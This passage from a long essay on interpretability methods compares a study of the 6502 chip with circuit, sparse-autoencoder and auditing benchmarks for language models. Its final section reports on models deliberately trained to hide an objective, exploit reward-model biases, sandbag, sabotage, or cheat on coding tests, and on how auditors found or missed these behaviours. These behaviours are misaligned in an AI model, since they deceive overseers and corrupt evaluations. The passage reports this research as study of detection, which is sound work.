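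Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. The chip has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors. At the speed of Jonas and Kording's simulator, running every pair of lesions as far as the first visible pixels would take about a year on one computer, and much less on many. Checking every possible case is much less practical. An eight-bit adder has 131,072 possible inputs, which make over 17 billion pairs of runs for each patched wire. The 6502's registers together hold more than 50 bits, so they alone have over 10¹⁵ possible states.

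Random samples can replace a complete check when effects are common. If patching a wire changes the output in half of all pairs, as with P and the sum, 20 random pairs will almost certainly reveal it. But some important effects are rare. In an eight-bit adder, the carry into the lowest column affects the carry out of the highest only if the two numbers differ in every column, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening with random numbers. The incoming carry must also differ between the two runs, so patching it changes the final carry in only 1 pair in 512. A researcher who tried 100 random pairs would have an 82 per cent chance of missing the effect. One who suspected that carries travel from column to column could find it with a single pair, by adding 255 and 0 with and without an incoming carry.

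Researchers also need a hypothesis to choose what to patch. If the accumulator holds 4 in one run and 7 in another, copying only the lowest bit of the 7 turns the 4 into a 5. To test whether the chip treats all eight bits as a number, a researcher needs to copy all eight, which turns the 4 into a 7. There are about 6 × 10²³ ways to choose eight transistors from 3,510. The engineers' libraries of known parts make such a search manageable, but patching provides no equivalent way to narrow it.

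On the 6502, the experimenter also has to decide which moments in two runs correspond. The adder's output depends only on its current inputs, but the 6502 stores results and may take different branches of a program in different runs. The runs can then drift out of step, so the same wire may serve unrelated functions in each at the same clock cycle. The experimenter could compare the cycles just after each run fetches an addition instruction, but that already assumes that the chip fetches instructions.

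A language model is far larger. *The Giant Hippocampus* compares the chip's 3,510 transistors with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, about 50 million times as many. The comparison is loose, since a parameter is usually the strength of a connection, not a working part. Some networks are easier to analyze because they repeat the same weights many times. Olah estimates that early vision in one image-recognition network has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, against about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. The 6502 also repeats much of its circuitry for each bit, but an analyst of the chip would first have to find the copies.

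The adder example avoided all these difficulties because its formulas were already known. It was easy to think of holding C at 0 or adding a copy of P because the consequences were clear in advance. Lindsay warns that knowing the correct answer can make a method look more successful than it is, because that knowledge partly guides the analysis. She prefers to test methods on trained networks that nobody understands yet. The analyst would use a method to form a hypothesis, then run a new experiment that could refute it. If a method revealed a mechanism nobody had thought of, and experiments confirmed it, that would be stronger evidence for the method than recovering an adder.

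A drawback of her approach is that an experiment can confirm a prediction without showing how much of the mechanism the analyst has missed. For example, someone who kept C at 0 could make many correct predictions about the adder and never discover what H does.

### Would feature dictionaries suit binary logic?

Sparse autoencoders might supply some of the missing hypotheses, since they don't need to know what to look for. *Position* (2025) recommends using them for exactly this purpose, to discover unknowns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

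a ≈ Dz + b

Here a is a list of d activity values from the network. D is the dictionary, and each of its m columns describes one feature as a pattern of activity. The list z gives the strength of each feature, and b is a constant. There are many more features than activity values (m is much larger than d), but training pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a few features describe any one input.

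The dictionary is designed this way because units in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature an overlapping pattern across many units, and the dictionary is meant to separate these patterns. The 6502 presents almost the opposite problem. Each wire already carries one well-defined signal, but a number is spread over eight wires, so an analyst has to combine their signals.

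The adder shows how a dictionary could go wrong. The activity to describe is that of eight wires: the three inputs, the two outputs, and P, G and H. One dictionary has a feature for each wire, with 3.5 active on average. Another has a feature for each of the eight input combinations, so exactly one is active at a time. Both reproduce the activity perfectly, but training would favour the second because it is sparser. That dictionary is just the truth table in another form. One of its features would stand for "A and C are 1, B is 0", and none would show that the circuit compares A with B and then deals with the carry.

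On an eight-bit adder, such a table would need 131,072 features. A smaller dictionary would have to find some shared structure, but it would not necessarily find the bits. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the underlying problem as one of uniqueness. It also raises a second problem, faithfulness, because in practice the pressure to keep few features active always reduces accuracy somewhat.

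*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theory of when these methods recover the true features. It assumes that features are active independently of one another and that each is zero with a fixed probability, which can be set high to make features rare. The adder fits these assumptions badly, because A, B, C and P are each active half the time, and P and G are never active together.

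Some of the chip's control lines would suit a dictionary better. The line that loads the X register is inactive during most instructions, so a dictionary might isolate its rare signal. If so, dictionaries would complement the engineers' programs, which are good at finding regular parts such as adders but much worse at control logic. This is worth testing on the 6502, and the simulator could supply as much activity as the training needs.

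A dictionary also describes a stand-in for the network and not the network itself. This matters most for transcoders, a related method that trains a sparse network to reproduce the output of one of the original's layers. A replacement for the adder could compute the carry as

(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)

and be right for every input. Yet it has no counterpart to P or H, so anyone who read the mechanism from the replacement would describe the wrong circuit.

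Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable such stand-ins are in five families of language models. They searched for changes to a sentence that would disrupt its 20 most active features, then compared the top 20 before and after. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between sparse-autoencoder features to 0.37 on average across layers (1 means identical sets), which corresponds to keeping about 11 of the 20. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13, or fewer than 5 of the 20.

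Some of this may come from the original model rather than the stand-in. Ladner and Althoff note that replacing a single word with a synonym also changed the original model's next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases, so the model itself was sometimes computing something different. Separating the two causes requires comparing the stand-in directly with the layer it replaces. They did this too, and found that the mismatch grew in later layers.

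### Learned and designed systems

Neuroscience's methods did poorly on the chip, but similar methods have found units in trained networks that respond to recognisable things. Researchers can often change a network's behaviour predictably by activating these units. Petrucco thinks the results differ because the chip and the networks came about in different ways.

Engineers build a computer in layers and hide the workings of each layer from the others. Transistor designers and video game programmers can therefore ignore the details of each other's work. As long as the interface between two layers stays the same, engineers can redesign one without changing the other. This gives us little reason to expect a transistor's activity to track anything in the game.

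Brains and trained networks have no such interfaces. Training changes all the weights gradually, according to how each affects the final result, and it can't replace one part while the rest stays the same. As Petrucco puts it, "Learning does not refactor." He suggests that this process ties internal states more closely to the outside world. His examples from brains include neurons that respond to one particular celebrity and experiments that erase specific memories. His example from language models is a learned procedure called induction. If one word has followed another earlier in a text, the model becomes more likely to predict the same pair again, even for words that never appeared in its training data.

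This plausibly explains why the chip study's results look so much worse than those from brains, but part of the difference may come from the choice of variable. The line that loads X would look as neatly tuned as any famous neuron if it were plotted against the instructions instead of the brightness of a pixel. Interpretability researchers usually have more freedom to choose the variable, because they can look at what activates a unit before deciding what to call it.

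Clear tuning is also weaker evidence of function than it seems, even in learned systems. Lindsay cites several studies of trained networks in which the selectivity of single units mattered far less to performance than neuroscientists tend to assume. In some cases, stronger selectivity was associated with worse performance.

A network could do the adder's job with three units that switch on when at least one, at least two and all three of the inputs are 1, respectively. The sum is the first unit minus the second plus the third, and the carry is the second. Every internal unit then correlates with the sum (0.38, −0.5 and 0.38), whereas in the gate version P, the wire that matters most, has a correlation of zero. Training might well find the counting solution, but an engineer could also build it, and its units would be just as easy to interpret. How easily someone can interpret the recordings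 depends on which solution the system uses. Petrucco's argument therefore depends on the further claim that training tends to produce the more readable solutions.

He offers the idea as a guess and asks readers whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. He thinks neuroscientists can understand both brains and language models in the sense of finding internal variables that track the world, or sometimes steering behaviour through them. But he thinks they can't give a complete account of how either produces a given result, as precise as our account of how turning a key starts an engine.

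One way to test his explanation would be to train many networks on a task that a designed circuit already performs, such as adding two bytes, and apply the same methods to the networks and the circuit. The task and the variables would then be the same for both. If the trained networks were consistently easier to interpret, learning would be a much more likely reason than it is now.

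## Neural networks whose circuits or features are known

A fair test of Petrucco's idea, or of any interpretability method, needs networks that someone already understands. Researchers have made some by building a chosen circuit into the weights. They have also used tasks, such as board games, where they know at least part of what a network has to track.

### Building a circuit into a network

The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Users can then check what a method finds against the program, as we did with the adder. But a compiled network is rather like the 6502, and may be too clean to stand in for a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activity values are zero and that its features never overlap. A method could look good on such a network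 just by discarding everything that is always zero.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more natural networks to keep a known circuit. They first assign each step of the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. During training, they patch the program and the network in the same way and compare the outputs. Suppose that they assign P, the adder's comparison of A and B, to a certain head. Whenever copying P from one run into another changes the program's sum, copying the head's activity between the same two runs should change the network's sum as well, and training penalises the network if it doesn't. The total penalty is

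Σ Loss(H(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s))

where H is the program, N the network, b the target input, s the source input, V a step of the program and Π(V) the components assigned to that step.

A network could satisfy this rule and still do part of the calculation in components that have no assigned step. Gupta and colleagues therefore patch those components too, and penalise any change in the answer. They trained each network until it passed both kinds of check on every validation example. The circuits for 85 of the collection's 86 networks came from compiled programs. The remaining network does a language task called indirect object identification, such as completing "When Anna and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to" with "Anna".

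Even these circuits are not known with certainty. Patching a component outside the circuit must not change the answer, but that component can still supply a constant that later parts rely on. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced activity with its average, but that some others also mattered when they replaced it with zero (zero ablation). They note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, but accept that the circuits may not be "entirely true".

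They tested five methods on 16 of the networks, using AUROC to score how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the rest. A method called ACDC, which patches connections and discards those that make little difference, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons had found no significant difference, but they relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be incomplete.

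Gupta and colleagues call their collection a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that fails on small networks with a single task will not succeed on large language models. I think this is slightly too strong, since their own results suggest an exception. Training the networks to perfection left very small gradients (a gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change in activity). This may have handicapped some methods that rely on gradients, which might do better on an ordinary network.

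### Recovering a circuit and reproducing behaviour

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on four language models whose circuits nobody designed. The models had between 117 million and 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The researchers also trained one network with a known circuit for indirect object identification, following Gupta and colleagues' approach.

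On that network, they could score recovery, meaning how well a method ranks the true connections above the others. On the language models, they could only score faithfulness, which is how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it has values from a different input. They define it as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how much higher the model's output is for the right answer than for the answer that would be right for the other input. C is the circuit, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit with the same m as the whole model scores 1, and one with the same m as the fully patched model scores 0.

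A larger circuit usually scores higher, so Mueller and colleagues calculated f for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections. They then took the area between the resulting curve and 1:

mismatch = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. A perfect match at every size gives 0.

Patching every connection separately takes a run for each, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

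effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

where a is a component's activity and a′ is the value that would replace it. This can be inaccurate if the response is not linear, so a variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs or the two activity values. The table compares recovery of the known circuit with mismatch in GPT-2 Small, both for indirect objects.

| Method | Recovery (higher is better) | Mismatch (lower is better) |
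|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activity | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

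Patching each connection gave the best match to GPT-2's behaviour but the worst recovery of the known circuit. Its recovery score was below chance, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They add that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together. The method also did badly on Qwen-2.5, with a mismatch of 0.49.

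The two columns come from different networks, so they don't prove that recovery and faithfulness conflict within a single network. Calculating both scores on the network with the known circuit would show whether they do. The recovery scores also come from only one network, and random rankings averaged 0.44 over three attempts, not the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. There is still good reason to keep the two measures separate, because if two components do the same job and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful while leaving out half of what the network uses.

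A low mismatch doesn't guarantee a small circuit either. A method could fail completely at every circuit size below 1 per cent of the connections and add only about 0.01 to its mismatch score. In a large model, 1 per cent may still be far too many connections for a person to follow.

Mueller and colleagues also report the area under f itself, which is larger for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average on both areas. On Gemma-2, its area under f for indirect objects was 3.20, so its circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the whole model did, averaged over all circuit sizes. Such circuits include the parts that support the right answer and leave out those that work against it. They may be useful to someone who wants to improve performance, but they describe the whole model's behaviour poorly.

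### Combining circuit methods

A public competition on the same benchmark came close to testing methods in combination. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team, Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the connection scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask. On the indirect-object task, this raised the area under f from 2.30 for the best single method to 2.43 on GPT-2, and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen-2.5. Mismatch stayed within 0.01 of the best single method in all three combinations of model and task that the team submitted.

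Averaging the four methods does not provide convergent evidence, because it hides their disagreements instead of using one method to test another's claim. The methods could also easily share errors, since three were versions of attribution patching and the fourth, a mask, started from the scores of one of them.

A second team resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose effect kept switching between positive and negative. This gave some of the lowest mismatches in the competition, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the mismatch was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best single method. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. They give no recovery scores for any submitted method, so the competition doesn't show whether combining methods helps find a known circuit.

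### Chess and Othello positions

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but not what their activity represents. To work that out, researchers need a list of features the network should have. Such a list is hard to write for ordinary language but much easier for a board game.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two transformers trained to predict moves, one in chess and one in Othello. The networks received only lists of moves, without the board positions, but the chess network still predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, which would be very hard without some record of where the pieces are. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting colour, and 64 squares, so the researchers had 768 yes-or-no facts to look for in the chess network, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and 128 in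 the Othello network.

They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. The first score, coverage, takes each fact and finds the single feature that matches it best. It measures the match with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the average of these best scores over all the facts.

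The second score, board reconstruction, tests features in combination. The researchers used 1,000 games to find features that indicate a fact with at least 95 per cent precision. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its features was active, and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. The table gives the best results.

| | Chess: coverage / reconstruction | Othello: coverage / reconstruction |
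|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

The probes, which were trained on the correct boards, show that nearly all the information is in the network's activity. The autoencoders captured much of it without labels. The large gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features represent something other than one piece on one square. Suppose a feature is active only in a common opening that always has a white knight on f3. It has perfect precision for the knight, but if it is active in only a fifth of the positions with a knight there, its F1 score is 0.33. Several such features together could still reveal the knight in most games.

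The choice of facts can also make a good dictionary look bad. These networks typically represent pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A feature for "my disc is on this square" therefore means a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. If the researchers had compared it with disc colours on every turn, it would have seemed unreliable. They avoided this by using only the activity just before white's move, which they could do because they already knew how the network represents ownership.

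Doubling the number of features improved both the coverage and reconstruction scores, but it didn't change the older measures of how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders rebuilt the activity. Neither score involves an intervention, so a feature could score perfectly even if the network never used it, just as the adder never used its unconnected copy of P. Researchers still use the Othello network, for instance in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which concerns violations of the game's rules.

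### Dictionaries made with the answer in hand

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, test features by intervening on them in GPT-2 Small as it identifies indirect objects. They build a good dictionary of features from labelled examples, without assuming that they know the model's true features, and test whether a sparse autoencoder can produce one that is as useful.

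Earlier work on this circuit had identified three relevant facts about a sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of them appears first. Makelov and colleagues approximate a component's activity as its overall average plus one vector for each fact:

a ≈ E[a] + u(next name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

The vector for "Anna" as the next name is the average activity over sentences in which Anna should come next, minus the overall average. If the activity contains no linear trace of a fact, the vectors for that fact shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows, so the method is unlikely to produce a feature that isn't there.

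They then check whether the model can still do the task when this approximation replaces the real activity, and how much performance drops when they remove it. They also edit single facts. For example, subtracting the vector for Anna and adding the one for Clara should change the next name without affecting the other two facts.

Edits made with some autoencoders trained specifically on sentences of this kind were about as effective as edits made with the labelled dictionary. Makelov and colleagues also found that autoencoders tend to split what seems to be one concept into many features. Their approach allows for a dictionary that divides the activity differently from theirs, as long as it gives similar control, but it still depends on choosing the right facts. They tried other sets of facts, which worked no better, and they were guided by a detailed earlier study of the circuit, which does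 not exist for most behaviours.

Mueller and colleagues judged autoencoders less favourably in the second half of their benchmark, which covers more models and tasks. They propose a simple procedure that a model might follow, then test whether some part of its activity plays the role of one variable in that procedure. For addition, the variable is the carry. The units column carries 1 in 17 + 25 and nothing in 30 + 47. Copying the activity that represents the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

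The table gives the percentage of such patches that had the expected effect in Llama-3.1, averaged over the layers. The first method learns which directions in the activity to copy, guided by the proposed procedure. The next two choose what to copy from the model's individual units or from an autoencoder's features, and the last copies everything.

| Variable | Learned directions | Individual units | Autoencoder features | All activity |
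|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carry | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The learned directions had an advantage because they were trained to maximise this score. Individual units did better than autoencoder features on all three variables without such an advantage, since the same procedure selected both. This may be consistent with the findings of Makelov and colleagues, whose best results came from autoencoders trained on the task itself, while Mueller and colleagues used publicly available ones. But researchers looking for unknown features will usually have to start with a general autoencoder.

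The carry is the hardest result to interpret. The best layer reached only 65 per cent in Llama-3.1, and in Gemma-2 every method did about as well as chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no variable for the carry, or may store it in a way that linear methods cannot detect. In the 6502, failing to find the carry would count against the method, because the designers put one there. In the language models, the carry procedure is only a hypothesis, so a low score could mean that either the hypothesis or the method is wrong.

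More flexible methods don't necessarily resolve this. In the 2025 competition, adding a nonlinear step raised the score for continents in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 but left the score for the carry at 53. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible methods can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, so a high score on the carry would have needed further checks.

### Readable features in random networks

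Language models have no board to reconstruct, so researchers often judge an autoencoder by how easily another language model can describe its features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether being easy to describe shows that the features reflect anything the network has learned.

They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

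- the normal trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the patterns by which words enter the model;
- the trained model with a new random pattern for each occurrence of a word.

The last version is a control that should produce no meaningful features, because nothing identifies a word from one occurrence to the next.

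For 100 features from each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether the feature had been active on marked words in a set of passages. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smaller models, the random networks scored worse relative to the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that such scores can distinguish trained from random networks with a single layer. The overlap seems to grow with model size, so comparing trained networks with random ones matters most for the large models that people most want to understand.

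Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Any one passage contains only a few of the many things that text can be about, so its representation may already be a combination of a few features. In the notation used earlier for autoencoders, suppose that the input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active. Multiplying it by a random table of weights, W, gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries are still active, and only the dictionary has changed, from D to WD. An autoencoder could therefore recover the features of the text from an untrained layer. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations, random networks with such a step seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this happens in Pythia.

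They did find a difference in the kinds of feature. For each one, they measured how its activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

−Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word t. (In practice, the model divides some words into pieces.) A feature that is active on only one word scores 0, and one spread evenly over eight words scores 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low. One of their features, for example, was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". Such features are easy to describe, but they only show which word is present.

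Given this result, a high average description score can't be taken to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. The result also weakens Petrucco's case a little, because readable features can appear without any learning. As Heap and colleagues say explicitly, it does not show that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. It also doesn't undermine the chess and Othello scores, which were much lower for random networks. To represent the whole board, a network has to combine information from many moves, and random weights apparently do this very badly.

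An equivalent test for language would have to look for features that depend on more than the current word. In the largest Pythia model, Heap and colleagues found features that were active on many different words and still matched their descriptions. These features appeared only in the trained version, but they were not apparent from the average score because it also included the many features that simply detect a word.

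## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Most of the tests so far scored one method at a time, and the people running them usually knew the answer. In a blind audit, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a language model, and other investigators try to find it with a range of tools. Of the existing tests, this comes closest to testing a whole toolkit. However, the researchers who planted the behaviour know only what the model does or aims at, not how the network produces it.

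### The hidden-objective audit

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran such an audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, a program that rates answers during training in place of people. If a reward model is biased, for example towards answers that recommend films, a language model can exploit the bias to score well without giving better answers.

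Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, following the same three stages:

1. Train the model on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models.
2. Train it to give answers that exploit those biases.
3. Train it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

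The researchers left five biases out of the second stage to test whether the model had learned a general objective rather than just a list of habits. The model had only read about these five, but the second stage made it exploit them more often too. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise this way. Two models can therefore share many habits even if only one has anything like the general objective.

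*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how well a toolkit works. If we treat them as a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. Comparisons between tools are even weaker. Suppose the team that failed had been the only one without a certain tool. Even if the tool made no difference, a single failure would happen to that team a quarter of the time. The same people can't repeat an audit to provide more data once they know the answer.

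Third-person sampling, a fairly simple technique, gave strong clues. The auditor gives the model a text about an AI assistant's strange behaviour and lets it continue the text. Marks and colleagues found that 11.4 per cent of the continuations revealed information about reward-model biases. At that rate, an auditor who made 20 attempts would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one such continuation. In the replication, the technique almost never worked, so a method's success can depend on details of how researchers planted the behaviour.

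Anthropic later repeated the audit with AI agents, language models that can use tools over many steps and start each attempt with no memory of the last. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Extra attempts alone could explain the improvement, because at a 13 per cent success rate, at least one of four independent agents would succeed about 43 per cent of the time. Repeated runs of one agent also don't provide convergent evidence, because they share the same tools and weaknesses.

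Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agents' success. The training data included documents that described the biases, so an agent that found those documents had nearly found the answer. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same audit it used for testing, so the agent's success rate may be unrepresentative.

### Finding a behaviour and explaining a mechanism

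An auditor can find a hidden behaviour without understanding how the system produces it. Subramanyan and colleagues, for example, planted a Trojan in a processor to zero the accumulator's results after five XOR instructions in a row. Someone who ran enough programs could discover this rule and pass an audit without opening the chip. To explain the mechanism, they would have to find the extra counter and the circuit that forces the result to zero.

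Jonas and Kording chose the games, so they already knew the chip's behaviour and wanted to know how the chip produced it. In a blind audit, auditors have to identify the planted behaviour. If that behaviour had been running Donkey Kong, "it runs Donkey Kong" would have been a complete answer.

The hidden objective could likewise come from different mechanisms. The network might use one shared process to estimate what a reward model would score highly, or a separate process for each bias described in its training text. Either could make it exploit the five biases left out of the second stage.

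In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence that the model's planted habits share a process. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and also when it read the training documents about such biases. A stronger test would be to suppress this feature and see whether the habits disappeared together while the model's other abilities stayed the same.

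The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature among the 20 most active ones. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who didn't know the objective might have ignored it. The replication did not include a blind audit, and its authors say they don't know whether the feature would have helped in one.

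### AuditBench: tools alone and with an investigator

AuditBench has many more models and runs than the hidden-objective audit. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and purely positive feedback for researchers at Anthropic. They taught each model its behaviour through either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

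The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and set-up, or 11,648 in total. The table gives the success rates for several set-ups, averaged over all the models. In the tools with automatic prompts, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the responses to the investigator.

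| Tool added to chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continue raw text, automatic prompts | 58.0 |
| Write the user's next message, automatic prompts | 53.2 |
| Choose how the answer begins, automatic prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, without automatic prompts | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steer the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools use only the model's text. The five tools that use its internal activity helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had weaker training against admitting them. On those models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they did about 3.5 percentage points worse on average than chat alone. No tool raised success on the hardest models by more than 2.1 points.

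Without this extra training, asking the models directly would often have been enough to reveal their behaviour. In a summary of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before it, models taught by documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and models taught by conversations on about 9 per cent. The stronger training reduced both figures to about 2 per cent or less.

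Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator agent, by checking whether its output contained good evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent barely used them. For example, it never tried the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering towards honesty often made models generate confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

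As with the 6502's adders, the hard part was thinking of the right hypothesis, and even good evidence did not always lead to it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

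In other cases the evidence was enough to identify the planted behaviour. In one group of models, that behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one of these models, chat alone revealed it in 1 of 16 runs, and chat with the sparse autoencoder revealed it in 8. Having the model continue raw text with automatic prompts revealed it in 15, so access to the network's internal activity was not essential.

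Each set-up in AuditBench adds only one tool to chat, so AuditBench does not test tools in combination. The Petri results suggest that combining tools could hurt as well as help. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The agent relied on the transcripts and explored less for itself, so it missed things it would otherwise have found.

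### Audits that include normal models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses aren't penalised as long as one of the ten is right. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave investigators five models, two of which deliberately scored below their real ability on some tests. The other three didn't underperform but could have odd habits meant to mislead the investigators, such as overusing double negatives.

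In the first phase, the investigators spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. Calling all five normal would have been correct for three.

Their methods also disagreed. The probes correctly raised suspicion about one underperforming model, but they were also triggered by the odd habits of normal models. The investigators had trouble deciding how far to trust the probes, and relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting. Having several methods did not help them much because they lacked a good idea of when each was likely to be wrong.

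In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved normal models too. The investigators finished with two correct classifications out of five. Other methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were which, so Taylor and colleagues do not count this as strong evidence that those methods would have worked in the blind test.

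*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Three of its five models sabotaged Anthropic's work but were not trained to evade detection, and the other two were normal. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test transcripts. One researcher then used its reports and transcripts to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right 1 time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck, though it comes from a single auditor and a kind of sabotage that is easy to detect.

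The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor almost always detected the sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but averaging those scores with thousands of others, many from transcripts with unrelated misbehaviour, hid the evidence. Averaging over a whole session can similarly hide the brief bias that follows the silencing of LIP. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts and did not need to know how the networks produced the sabotage.

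### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a model on that one subject, whereas ordinary training covers an enormous range of material. A planted behaviour may therefore leave unusually clear traces in the network. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

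Even so, tools that read or use the network's activity varied widely in how well they revealed the behaviour. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into the model's normal training data, and generally much harder when the model had learned it from another model's answers. An audit score therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour, even when the behaviour is equally strong.

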